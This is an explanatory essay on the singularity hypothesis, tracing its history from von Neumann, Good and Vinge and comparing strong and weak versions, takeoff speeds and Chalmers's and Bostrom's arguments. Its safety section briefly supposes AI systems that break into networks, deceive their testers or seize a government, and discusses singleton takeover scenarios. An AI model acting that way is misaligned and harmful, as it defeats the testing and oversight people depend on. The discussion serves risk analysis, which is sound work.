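# Strong and Weak Versions of the Singularity Hypothesis, and Whether a Global Brain Could Match Human Intelligence

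## What the singularity hypothesis claims and where it came from

The singularity hypothesis is the claim that once artificial intelligence (AI) can contribute to AI research, machine intelligence will grow very rapidly for a period. Designing AI systems takes intelligence, so a sufficiently intelligent system could do part of that work, and its successors could do it better. A few mathematicians and statisticians developed the idea between the 1950s and the 1990s, long before any machine existed that could test it. Some defenders expect machine intelligence to exceed human ability by orders of magnitude, while others expect only a burst of progress large enough to matter for safety.

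The hypothesis centres on recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help to build the next. Suppose a company sets its best model to work on making training cheaper, and the model finds a change that saves a tenth of the cost. The company spends the saving on a larger model and gives it the same task, and the larger model finds a further improvement that the older one would have missed. The "self" that improves here is a line of systems, along with the company that trains them, rather than a single system rewriting its own mind. The loop becomes an intelligence explosion only if capability rises faster and faster, and the example does not guarantee that the improvements grow or arrive sooner each time.

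Software is the obvious place for such a loop, but *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, from the research organisation Forethought, which studies the arrival of advanced AI, also identifies loops in chip technology and chip production. The software loop has the shortest delays, because each round takes about as long as training a new model. The chip production loop has the longest, because it requires building factories.

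Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. It can be fast or slow, and it can be continuous or contain a jump. Speed and continuity are separate properties, since a continuous takeoff can still be very fast. Takeoff ends in superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest, so a chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify. The definition concerns only what the system can do, not whether it is conscious.

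### Von Neumann's remark

Histories of the singularity hypothesis usually begin with *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (Ulam, 1958), a memoir that Stanislaw Ulam wrote for the American Mathematical Society after his friend von Neumann died in February 1957. Von Neumann was a Hungarian-American mathematician who founded game theory and helped to shape the electronic computer. Ulam recalled a conversation with him about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes in human life that came with it. These seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form.

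That is all Ulam reported of the conversation. He did not date it or quote it directly, and his wording leaves it unclear whether the word "singularity" was von Neumann's or his own. Ulam (1957) sent a first draft to Robert Oppenheimer and described it as "written in haste" to meet a deadline, though he expected to have time for changes.

The remark gives little support to the later claims made in its name. It comes directly after von Neumann's worry that civilisation might one day stop valuing science, and it contains nothing about machines that design machines. In mathematics, an "essential singularity" is a point near which a function comes arbitrarily close to every possible value and so has no limit, not even infinity. Ulam gave no hint whether either man meant the phrase technically, but if either did, it suggests wild unpredictability rather than explosive growth.

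### Good's ultraintelligent machine

The argument itself comes from the British statistician I. J. Good, who gave an early version of it in a lecture at IBM in December 1958. *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959) is mostly about artificial neurons and turns to this argument at the end. Good said that once people have a good enough machine, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, they can use it to design an even better one. At that point, he wrote, "an 'explosion' will clearly occur", and machines will take over all the problems of science and technology. He thought the result could be a utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on what the machines did, so the important task was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

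Good also expected the change to be abrupt, because he thought a mechanical brain would probably not be really useful until it came close to a "critical size". There would then be only a very short time between having no very good machine and having a great many exceedingly good ones. He therefore favoured work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers, which would lengthen the transition and let people adapt. This claim about takeoff is separate from his claim about machines that design machines. Later experience counts against it, since companies found uses for AI systems that played games, sorted mail or translated text but fell far short of a human mind. Anyone who expects a sudden takeoff today therefore has to argue that machines designing better machines would cause it.

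The lecture also gives a more careful account of self-improvement. Good defines learning as what an organisation with an aim does when it modifies its procedure in the light of experience, in a way that tends to improve the procedure. "Organization", as Good uses it, can mean a laboratory as well as a machine. Learning "of type II" modifies the method of modification, and further types can follow above that. A chess player who studies lost games is learning in the ordinary sense. A player who notices that studying endgames helps more than studying openings, and changes the timetable accordingly, is doing type II learning. Recursive self-improvement is type II learning applied to building AI.

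A widely quoted version came a few years later, in Good's (1965) *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and that human intelligence would fall far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century.

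Most of this follows from the definition, since a machine that surpasses everyone at everything intellectual also surpasses everyone at designing machines. The word "unquestionably" is harder to justify. Even if a machine can design a better one, the new machine may be only slightly better or take a long time to design, and either would prevent an explosion.

Good saw both promise and danger in ultraintelligent machines. He opened the paper by stating that the survival of man depends on building one early. He expected the first to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, but declined to guess on what principles the later, machine-designed ones would work. The *Intelligence Explosion FAQ*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, ends its quotation from Good just before his condition that the machine be docile. Without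 that condition, he seems to promise that invention will be finished, whereas he said that this holds if people can control the machine and left open whether they can.

### Vinge's four routes

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, gave the idea its modern name and much of its audience. In an essay for a NASA symposium in March 1993, Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. Enthusiasts had been saying "thirty years" for thirty years already, as a friend pointed out to him, so he committed himself to dates: he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He listed four ways in which it might come about:

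- Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up" as a superhumanly intelligent entity.
- The links between people and computers might become so close that the users themselves would count as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists might find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

For Vinge, the essence of the singularity was the arrival of superhuman intelligence. He thought that von Neumann had still been talking about normal progress, and that Good had described the runaway growth in intelligence without pursuing its most disturbing consequence, that such a machine would be nobody's tool. Vinge argued by analogy that progress would then be rapid. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection works, while people run "what if" experiments in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster.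 He reasoned that machines running the same kind of simulation at much higher speed would open a gap of similar size. The analogy gives a reason to expect faster progress, but it gives no rate and leaves out research that has to wait for events in the physical world. Vinge admitted that he had only analogies to offer about what would happen in the days or months after superhuman intelligence arrived.

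Vinge also described what failure would look like, which few advocates had done. At a workshop in 1992, most participants estimated that computers would match the raw power of the human brain in ten to forty years. A minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than biologists generally supposed, in which case the computers of the day might fall short of the brain by as much as ten orders of magnitude. Vinge wrote that if the minority was right, hardware progress would begin to level off in the early 2000s because nobody would be able to automate the increasingly complex design work it required. The world would have some very powerful computers but no "intellectual runaway". Self-improvement in his essay takes the modest form of automated chip design, which he thought could fail.

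Vinge gave a large part of the essay to what he called intelligence amplification, the raising of human ability through better tools and connections. He thought this was very likely a much easier way to reach superhuman intelligence than AI alone, because the hardest development problems have already been solved in humans. Building on human abilities should be easier than working out what people are and then building machines that are all of that. His suggestions included chess tournaments for teams of humans and computers, and office networks that would make a working group into "a combination organism". He put the most emphasis on the Internet as a joint human and machine tool. He wrote that progress there was the fastest of anything he listed and "may run us into the Singularity before anything else".

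His evidence for this was weak. He believed that computer systems would already have collapsed under their own complexity without the "group mind" of Usenet, a network of discussion groups where system administrators helped one another. Usenet is a fair example of a group solving problems its members could not solve alone, but that does not show it was a superhuman intelligence, let alone that it could build a better version of itself. The phrase "wake up" is also ambiguous. It can mean becoming highly capable or becoming conscious, and only capability matters to the growth argument.

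Vinge also distinguished "weak superhumanity", a humanlike mind that simply runs faster, from "strong superhumanity", which would differ in quality. He suggested that a dog's mind running at high speed for a thousand years might never arrive at a human insight. These terms are unrelated to the strong and weak versions of the singularity hypothesis, which concern how long growth keeps accelerating. Towards the end of the essay, Vinge (1993) again connected strong superhumanity with the network. Such beings would probably communicate at bandwidths far above those of speech and writing. They might also copy and merge parts of themselves, or let a self grow and shrink with the problem at hand, so there might be no fixed number of minds at work.

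### Three meanings of one word

By the 2000s people were using "the singularity" for several different claims. Yudkowsky (2007), the founder of MIRI, sorted them into three schools. The first, accelerating change, is the claim that technological change feeds on itself, so that it is faster now than 500 years ago and was faster then than 5,000 years ago. A stronger form adds that this change follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, which allow forecasts. Contributors to the online forum LessWrong name the inventor Ray Kurzweil as the representative of this school and give 2045 as his date for the singularity. The general claim of accelerating change does not require any machine to improve itself.

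The event horizon school is named after the boundary of a black hole, beyond which an outside observer can see nothing. It argues that predicting what an agent will do requires being at least as clever as the agent, so humans cannot predict the future once cleverer minds are shaping it. As stated, the argument is too strong, because a weak chess player who cannot predict a grandmaster's moves can still predict who will win. The intelligence explosion school follows Good in arguing that an intelligence that makes itself smarter also gets better at making itself smarter still.

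Some of these claims could be true and others false, and they partly conflict. If smooth curves allow forecasts through 2045, there is no horizon at that date. A single superhuman mind could create a horizon even if it never improved itself. Evidence for one claim also doesn't easily support another. Falling computer prices, for example, support accelerating change but are little evidence of whether AI systems can design their successors. Identifying each school with one person is a little too simple, however. Vinge is usually associated with the horizon, and he did define the singularity as a point where "our models must be discarded", but he begins his essay with accelerating technology and calls the runaway the essence of the event.

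From here on, "singularity hypothesis" refers to the third claim, about an explosion. The phrase "intellectual singularity" is sometimes used instead, but it is best read as a descriptive label, not an established technical term.

Good and Vinge left two questions open. The first is how strong a claim the evidence supports. Good's "explosion" could mean a few years of unusually quick progress, or growth that keeps accelerating until machines are orders of magnitude beyond human ability, and evidence for a short burst need not support the stronger claim. The second is whether the intelligence must belong to a single mind. Good compared his machine with "any man", but modern computers are designed by firms and research communities, so a machine could outdo every engineer in an industry and still fall short of the industry as a whole. A group of people and machines might also pass the human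 level first, without any person in it becoming more intelligent. Vinge's network is one such group, and it is related to the "global brain" that writers have imagined since H. G. Wells.

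## What separates the strong version from the weak one

In their 2025 paper *Rebooting the Singularity*, Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, a philosopher at Rutgers University, and Tom Davidson of Forethought answered philosophers who had criticised the singularity hypothesis. They separated the modest reading of Good's "explosion" from the ambitious one. Syracuse University summarised their defence in its 2026 announcement of a lecture that Kirk-Giannini gave under the same title.

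Both versions predict rapid progress once AI can contribute to AI research. In the strong version, growth keeps accelerating long enough to carry AI orders of magnitude beyond human ability in a short time. The weak version requires only that AI research done by AI bring a short burst of progress large enough to matter for safety. The strong version implies the weak one, because an explosion begins with a burst, but the weak version does not imply the strong one. An objection that applies only to the later stages of an explosion therefore does not refute the weak version.

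The loop could start with a system less capable than Good's ultraintelligent machine. An AI system that writes half of a laboratory's code but cannot choose a good research question already contributes to AI research. The loop could therefore succeed or stall long before any machine meets Good's definition.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) applies the term "recursive self-improvement" to loops in which intelligence explodes, progress only speeds up by some multiple, or the gains soon fizzle out. Only an explosion that continues far past the human level fits the strong version. A faster but steady rate of progress can fit the weak version, and so can a loop that fizzles out, if it first produces enough progress to matter. Showing that AI systems help build their successors is therefore not enough to establish either version.

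### The hypothesis that Thorstad attacks

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the Vanderbilt University philosopher David Thorstad defines the strong version in three parts: a quantity that grows, a claim that its growth accelerates, and a claim that this growth leads to a discontinuity in human history. His quantity is the general intelligence of artificial agents, which grows through recursive self-improvement.

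"Accelerating" can refer to absolute or relative growth. A quantity that goes from 1 to 2 to 4 to 8 adds more at each step, so its absolute growth accelerates, but its relative growth stays the same because it doubles every time. Thorstad points out that this exponential growth is often too slow for an explosion. If intelligence grew by 2 per cent a year, it would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold. If it doubled every two years, it would still take twenty years.

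Most models of an intelligence explosion therefore use hyperbolic growth, in which the percentage growth rate keeps rising and intelligence approaches infinity at a finite date. Thorstad's example is a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, author of *Superintelligence* (2014). In that model, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by about 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months.

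The acceleration also has to last. Thorstad compares it with the growth of world population, which rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. In a well-known model from 1960, a hyperbolic curve fitted to population growth reached infinity by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and Thorstad cites projections that the population will level off at around 11 billion by 2100. No one could have told from the early data when the acceleration would end.

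Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about finite systems in general in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report. Frictions usually slow growth long before it reaches a singularity, so the curve is S-shaped, rising ever more steeply and then flattening. An S-curve is compatible with both versions. If it flattens a little above the human level, only the weak version is true, and if it flattens a thousand times higher, the strong version is true as well. Genewein and colleagues consider it unknown at what point frictions would slow the automation of AI research.

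Thorstad bases the required level of intelligence on what advocates expect. Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel, two AI researchers, set the minimum at a general intelligence 100 to 1,000 times the human level. The philosopher David Chalmers considers a machine at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. In Thorstad's formulation, growth continues until such machines are firmly in control of human destiny, whether they upload everyone into digital form or make humanity extinct.

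Thorstad's target is therefore the strong version plus a further claim, since reaching a certain level of intelligence does not by itself imply a break in human history. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) also divides singularity accounts into three premises: acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. It describes the physicist Eric Chaisson as expecting acceleration and superintelligence but rejecting discontinuity. He thinks that a single physical quantity, the energy density rate, traces the evolution of galaxies, living things and machines, so a mind beyond ours would be the next step in a very old process. If Chaisson is right, the hypothesis as Thorstad states it is false, but machines might still far exceed human ability.

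Thorstad's objections, which include the growing difficulty of finding new ideas and the limits set by physics, are mostly about how far the growth in intelligence could go. He concedes that falling research productivity may not be a severe threat to research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. It threatens research that aims to go many orders of magnitude further, because a small loss in each round compounds over many rounds, and a short burst needs only a few. Thorstad wrote before Kirk-Giannini and Davidson and was not judging their weak version, but his concession leaves considerable room for it.

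### Other distinctions with similar names

Vinge's distinction between weak superhumanity (a faster humanlike mind) and strong superhumanity (a better mind) is different from the distinction between the weak and strong versions of the singularity hypothesis. Thousands of humanlike AI researchers running at fifty times human speed might bring about the strong version, if each round of their work made the next round easier. A company might also achieve strong superhumanity by building one mind of better quality than any human's, only for growth to stop at once because neither that mind nor anyone else could improve on it.

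*Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) draws a related distinction. It defines a speed explosion as a rapid increase in computational resources and an intelligence singularity as infinite intelligence in finite time. Whether anyone perceives a speed explosion as an intelligence singularity depends on what speeds up. If a simulated researcher and everything around her run a hundred times faster, she notices no change, but an outside observer sees a century of her work in a year.

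Another pair of terms, "weak singularity" and "strong singularity", is even easier to confuse with the two versions. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) defines a weak singularity as machine intelligence exceeding human intelligence, and a strong singularity as machine intelligence approaching infinity in finite time. Slow progress that passed the human level after two centuries would count as a weak singularity, but it would not confirm the weak version of the hypothesis, because there would have been no burst. The strong version requires a great deal of growth, but it does not require intelligence to approach infinity.

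#### Fast and slow takeoff

According to Thorstad, Bostrom calls a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days and moderate if it lasts months or years. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed an economic test in 2018. Under this test, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a full four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 per cent a year, whereas the world economy has lately grown by around 3 per cent.

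Suppose world output starts at 100. In a slow takeoff, it might reach 200 after four years and 400 after the fifth. In a fast takeoff, it might rise to 109 over three years and then double to 218 in the fourth. Output more than doubles over four years in the fast case too, but only because those years include the one-year doubling. The test therefore requires a four-year doubling to finish before the one-year doubling begins.

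"Slow" is a misleading word for this, because an economy that doubles in four years and then in one is accelerating very quickly by any historical standard, and Bostrom classes a transition that takes a few years as moderate. Christiano's slow takeoff is compatible with the strong version, since the doubling times could keep shrinking until AI was far beyond human ability. The weak version could be true without world output ever doubling in a year, for example if a laboratory made great progress but regulators kept its systems off the market, and the test would then have no result.

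#### Continuous and discontinuous progress

*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, an essay in the online debate between Christiano and MIRI, calls progress discontinuous if there is a sudden step in either what AI can do or how fast it improves. It gives world output over the last 10,000 years as an example of fast but continuous growth. That growth fits one hyperbolic curve, even though the industrial revolution looks like an explosion on a scale of millennia.

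Some technologies have improved gradually, and others have jumped. Guns were at first worse than crossbows and improved through many small inventions. The Wright brothers achieved powered flight in a short time, partly because so few people were working on the problem that a small team could make several breakthroughs in a row. Nuclear weapons jumped for a physical reason, since a bomb missing one crucial part produces no chain reaction. Lack of effort is a poor explanation for any future jump in AI, because advanced AI could be so profitable that many firms will build slightly worse versions first. Anyone who expects a jump therefore needs a reason to think that advanced AI, like the bomb, won't work if one crucial part is missing.

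Recursive self-improvement alone does not supply that reason. In Bostrom's account, the rate of progress changes abruptly twice, once when AI can do all the intellectual work that a human can, and once when AI does most of the work of improving itself. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* replaces these steps with a smooth curve, on the grounds that AI able to speed up research a little should come before AI able to speed it up a lot. Progress then accelerates before AI reaches the human level, so if the research is equally hard in both cases, a continuous takeoff reaches that level sooner than a discontinuous one.

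Thorstad uses "discontinuity" differently, to mean a break in human history, which smooth growth could cause if it were fast enough.

### Four invented cases

The cases below are imaginary, and their labels follow from the definitions. In each case, AI systems can already contribute to AI research.

| Case | Version it fits | Speed | Shape of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten years of progress in one year, then a plateau | Weak, if AI did the extra research | Fast | Continuous, unless most of the gain came in one step |
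| Steady exponential growth for decades | Neither | Depends on the growth rate | Continuous |
| A sudden jump from one discovery | Weak, if AI made the discovery and the jump matters for safety; otherwise neither | Fast | Discontinuous |
| Accelerating growth that stops just above human level | Weak, if AI research by AI drove it and it was quick | Fast or slow | Continuous |

Neither version describes steady exponential growth, which contains no burst and never accelerates in relative terms. Thorstad's formulation still allows "prolonged exponential" growth, and doubling every two years for two decades would multiply intelligence about a thousandfold. Without a burst, though, people would have twenty years of warning. Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that growth is unlikely to stay steady once a system works on itself. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes his argument that the process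 should either peter out rapidly or run away, because steady growth would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength. Even if he is right, a process that peters out might produce a sizeable burst first.

Whether a sudden jump in AI ability supports the strong version depends on who made the discovery behind it. If a human researcher working alone finds a method that doubles the ability of every AI system overnight, progress has been discontinuous and dangerous, but the jump is not evidence for or against recursive self-improvement. It would support the strong version only if the new systems then began to improve their successors at a rising rate.

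Accelerating growth in intelligence meets the definition of an intelligence explosion while it lasts, but if it stops just above human level, it falls short of the strong version. Someone who saw only the acceleration could not tell which version was coming true, just as someone who saw only the accelerating part of the last century's population figures could not tell where growth would end.

Ten years of progress in one year would be enormous, though far short of growth to infinity. Genewein and colleagues put past gains in algorithmic efficiency at about threefold a year, meaning that a given result needs a third as much computation each year. Ten years of such gains multiply efficiency by 3 to the power of 10, or nearly 60,000. But the strong version concerns ability relative to humans, and nobody has shown that a system with 60,000 times the effective computing power (computing power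 adjusted for better algorithms) is 60,000 times as able. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether steady exponential growth in effective computing power brings linear growth in ability, exponential growth or something in between. An advocate who counts computation may therefore call a gain of more than four orders of magnitude strong, while a critic who counts ability calls it weak.

### Whether the weak version is nearly as worrying

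According to the abstract of Kirk-Giannini's lecture at Syracuse University, the weak version should worry people concerned with AI safety almost as much as the strong one. He also thinks that it has much stronger arguments in its favour and faces weaker objections. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson also support the strong version with evidence and a growth model, but they argue that refuting it would not remove the reason for concern.

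An AI system need not be a thousand times cleverer than a person to do great damage. Being able to break into computer networks or deceive its testers may be enough. Safeguards against such systems take time to build, because researchers have to study the systems and governments have to pass laws. If a burst carries AI past the level that existing safeguards can handle, the danger exists even if the burst then stops.

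Suppose a company needs eighteen months to learn how to test each new generation of its systems, and a new generation arrives every two years. The tests are ready with six months to spare. If ten years of progress happened in one year instead, five generations would appear about ten weeks apart, and the company would still be learning how to test the first when the fifth was ready for use. Halting progress completely after that would not undo what the untested systems had already done.

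*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives a general reason to expect such a gap. Recursive self-improvement would probably speed up the processes that create risk more than the processes that reduce it, including technical safety research and deliberation inside the company. Much of the argument depends on this premise, which could be partly false. AI systems can do safety research too, and if they cut the eighteen months of testing to ten weeks, the company in the example would keep up. But faster computers in a laboratory don't make a board of directors or a parliament deliberate faster. The premise is therefore more secure for decisions that people insist on making themselves than for technical work.

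In the weak version, progress levels off after a short burst, which gives people time to study the systems they have built, repair the damage and write rules. Under the strong version, the gap between machines and people would keep widening. The weak version is nearly as worrying as the strong one only if the worst harm could happen during the burst and could not be reversed afterwards. For example, a flood of computer break-ins would be terrible but repairable, while the seizure of a government might be permanent.

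Thorstad also thinks extreme danger is harder to argue for without the strong version. The best-known argument for an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, comes from Bostrom and Yudkowsky. In it, a single project gets so far ahead that its superintelligence becomes the world's only decision-maker, which Bostrom calls a singleton. Thorstad thinks arguments without the singularity hypothesis face three problems: slower growth gives rivals and governments time to respond, less powerful systems may be unable to destroy humanity, and more distant threats are less urgent to address today.

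Some of these hurdles are lower for the weak version. The urgency hurdle hardly applies, because the weak version concerns how large a burst would be, not when it would happen, and Genewein and colleagues describe the automation of AI research as having already begun. The hurdle about rivals applies in part. Governments would have little time to respond during a quick burst. But a project that gains ten years of progress in one year keeps its lead only if its rivals cannot run the same loop a few months later, and they can catch up once it reaches the plateau.

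The hurdle about power is the hardest to clear. In a 2021 argument that Thorstad discusses, Joseph Carlsmith replaces Bostrom's almost unlimited "cognitive superpowers" with more ordinary ones such as hacking, money, social influence and access to weapons. Thorstad replies that getting from these to existential catastrophe would take far more argument. He notes that even using every existing nuclear weapon to kill as many people as possible would probably fall far short of existential catastrophe. A system just above human level, running in millions of copies, might still manage what no person or army could, but that needs a separate argument because it doesn't follow from the weak version. The weak version also doesn't support Good's conclusion that the machine would be the last invention people need ever make.

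If a burst counts only when it is "large enough to matter for safety", the weak version is worrying by definition, and the only uncertainty is whether such a burst will happen. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, an abstract for a talk, also makes safety part of its claim. It calls the most extreme takeoff scenarios highly improbable but says it is credible that recursive self-improvement may soon bring "safety-relevant changes" in what AI models can do.

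A defender of the weak version therefore has to say how large a burst of progress they expect. AI could plausibly double the speed of AI research for a year, but that would add only one year of progress, which existing safeguards might well handle. Ten years of progress in one year would overwhelm most of them, but the claim that AI could cause such a burst needs much better evidence than the claim about doubling, and support for the smaller burst does not carry over to the larger one.

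## The argument from self-improvement, premise by premise

Good went from one clever machine to an intelligence explosion in a couple of sentences, and his "unquestionably" covered several separate steps. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, pulled the steps apart so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say where the argument fails. He used "AI" for artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for AI as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. The argument runs:

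1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. If there is AI+, AI++ will follow soon after.
4. Therefore there will be AI++ before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so this is a much slower singularity than most advocates expect. Each line also includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban on research, or a machine that prefers not to build a successor. Diminishing returns do not count as a defeater, because the conclusion would be almost trivial if everything that could prevent a singularity counted.

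### Reaching the human level and passing it

Chalmers supported the first premise mainly with brain emulation, a simulation of the brain detailed enough to reproduce its behaviour. If the brain is a machine and people learn to simulate it that closely, the simulation will behave as intelligently as the original. He also argued that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers who can plan ahead should manage it faster. This second argument is weaker, because evolution may have produced intelligence only through extraordinary luck. Intelligent beings will always find that evolution succeeded on their own planet, however rarely it succeeds elsewhere. In a 2012 reply to his critics, Chalmers gave the evolutionary argument only a secondary role.

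Neither version of the singularity hypothesis strictly needs the first premise, since a system below the human level could start the self-improvement loop. Chalmers accepted this in principle but didn't find it obvious that such a system would exist.

The second premise holds if people build the first human-level AI by an "extendible" method, meaning one that they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Human reproduction isn't extendible, because parents can't have more intelligent children just by getting better at conceiving them. Brain emulation isn't either, because a more accurate emulation is no more intelligent than the brain it copies. Machine learning is extendible, because researchers can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer. The second premise is probably the safest of the three, since an opponent would have to claim that humans happen to sit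 at the top of the scale of intelligence, or that human engineers can build minds up to their own level and no further, and neither is likely.

### Why a better successor is not enough

The argument depends mostly on the third premise. Good defended it by reasoning that each machine can design a better one. Two series of numbers illustrate what this reasoning leaves out. Suppose the first machine scores 100 on some scale of intelligence and builds a successor that is 10 per cent better.

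- With constant gains of 10 per cent, the scores are 100, 110, 121, 133, 146 and so on.
- With gains that halve each time (10 per cent, 5 per cent, 2.5 per cent), the scores are 100, 110, 115.5, 118.4, 119.9 and so on.

Every machine in both series builds a better one. The first series passes ten times its starting point in the 25th generation and a hundred times in the 49th, but the second never reaches 122.

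To rule out the second series, Chalmers needs the proportionality thesis, which is that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. The thesis doesn't have to hold forever. A hundred generations would be enough if they led to superintelligence. The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that a series of shrinking gains reaches a limit. Chalmers answered that his definitions already exclude such a series, because each new system has to exceed the last by at least a fixed amount. That is correct, but it doesn't show that such a system will always be possible.

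Even constant gains don't guarantee fast growth. At one generation a year, the first series would take almost half a century to grow a hundredfold. Chalmers gets "soon after" by also assuming that AI+ will run on hardware much faster than the brain and so finish each round sooner.

The weak version does not need the proportionality thesis. Suppose the first successor is twice as able as its maker and each later gain is half the one before, so the gains are 100 per cent, 50 per cent, 25 per cent and so on. Ability would level off at about 4.8 times that of the original maker. This is too limited to be called an explosion, but if it happened within a year or two, the burst could easily be large enough to matter for safety.

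Chalmers supported the thesis by suggesting that the gap in design ability between Alan Turing and an average human is relatively small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average human would have designed nothing of importance. Thorstad finds two faults with this comparison. It covers only the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries remained, so it can't show that returns stay high over many rounds. It also conflates intelligence with design ability, though some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was and much worse at designing computers. Both criticisms succeed, and they leave the thesis with little direct support.

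Chalmers offers a version of the argument that doesn't use the word "intelligence". It needs only an ability that can be used to improve itself, such as programming, since better programmers might write programs that are even better at programming. But people care about programming mostly because of the other abilities that might come with it, such as doing science or waging war. If those abilities don't improve along with programming, the explosion is limited to programming. He considers it an open question how strongly these abilities correlate with programming ability.

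A teacher who heard Chalmers speak at Berkeley proposed a parody of the argument. In it, a "superteacher" is someone who teaches better than any existing teacher. Teaching teachers is part of teaching, so a superteacher could produce even better teachers, leading to a "teaching explosion", which nobody expects. Chalmers replied that a teacher who is 10 per cent better may not produce pupils who are 10 per cent better at teaching, and that the brain's capacity would limit the process anyway. AI design may well escape the second problem, since engineers can enlarge a computer. The proportionality thesis is the claim that it also escapes the first. Chalmers noted with mild disappointment that none of the 26 commentaries on his paper had focused on this thesis.

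### Optimisation power and recalcitrance

Bostrom's account in *Superintelligence*, as Thorstad presents it, divides the problem into two quantities:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of design effort going into the system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort it takes to raise the system's intelligence by one unit. An intelligence explosion requires high optimisation power and low recalcitrance for long enough.

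Suppose the system does the design work itself, so that a system twice as intelligent supplies twice the optimisation power. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially, perhaps quite slowly. To get growth that accelerates in percentage terms, Bostrom also assumes that recalcitrance equals 1 divided by intelligence, so it falls as intelligence rises. A system that has doubled in intelligence then applies twice the effort to a problem that is half as hard, and improves four times as fast as before. With this assumption, intelligence in his model reaches infinity in 18 months.

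Support for this premise comes from the history of computing. Bostrom imagines a system whose capacity doubles every 18 months under roughly constant human effort, about as fast as hardware and software have improved together. If constant effort produces ever larger absolute gains, each unit of improvement must take less effort than the last. That inference is valid, but Thorstad shows that research effort on computer chips did not stay constant. Keeping up Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, took 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. Intelligence also did not double each time the hardware did.

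Bostrom also gives more ordinary reasons for expecting low recalcitrance. For example, an AI trained on a small database might improve by reading the whole Library of Congress or by moving to more computers. Thorstad grants that such gains are plausible but denies that they lead to superintelligence. Humanity has long had the Library of Congress, and it has improved people's abilities only to a limited extent. Thorstad objects that the gains would not last, which counts against the strong version but not the weak one, which needs one-off gains that arrive together.

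### What brains and evolution suggest

The best evidence for low recalcitrance comes from biology. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) asks about "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much thinking ability a mind gains when it uses its existing ability to improve itself. He illustrates the question with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. The reaction grows if k, the average number of new neutrons that one neutron leads to, is above 1, and dies out if k is below 1. The Chicago reactor had a k of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes.

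In Yudkowsky's scheme, a k below 1 corresponds to a "fizzle", a k slightly above 1 to an "intelligence combustion" that resembles ordinary economic growth, and a k well above 1 to an explosion. The reactor also shows that how quickly returns arrive matters as much as their size. Its output grew slowly only because a small share of its neutrons were released late. If the prompt neutrons alone had given the same k, output would have doubled every tenth of a second.

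Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, so the passage from *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, to *Homo sapiens* did not take a hundredfold increase in hardware. Better neural algorithms probably account for most of the difference in ability. The brain also uses about a fifth of the body's energy. If a mutation let it do the same work on slightly less energy, and extra thinking were worth little, evolution should have shrunk the brain to save energy. Brains grew instead, so better algorithms must have made additional brain tissue more valuable. Economists call this pattern the Jevons paradox. For example, when lighting becomes cheaper, people may buy so much more of it that they spend more in total.

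The timing of human evolution also suggests that each improvement was not much harder than the last. If it had been, the later stages should have taken far longer than the earlier ones. By Yudkowsky's rough figures, *Australopithecus* took 3.2 million years to become *Homo erectus*, which took only 1.8 million years to become *Homo sapiens*. He acknowledges that natural selection may have favoured intelligence more strongly in the later period. He adds that a mutation with a very small advantage will probably disappear by chance before it spreads, so the evolution of intelligence would have nearly stopped if the benefit of each mutation had dwindled.

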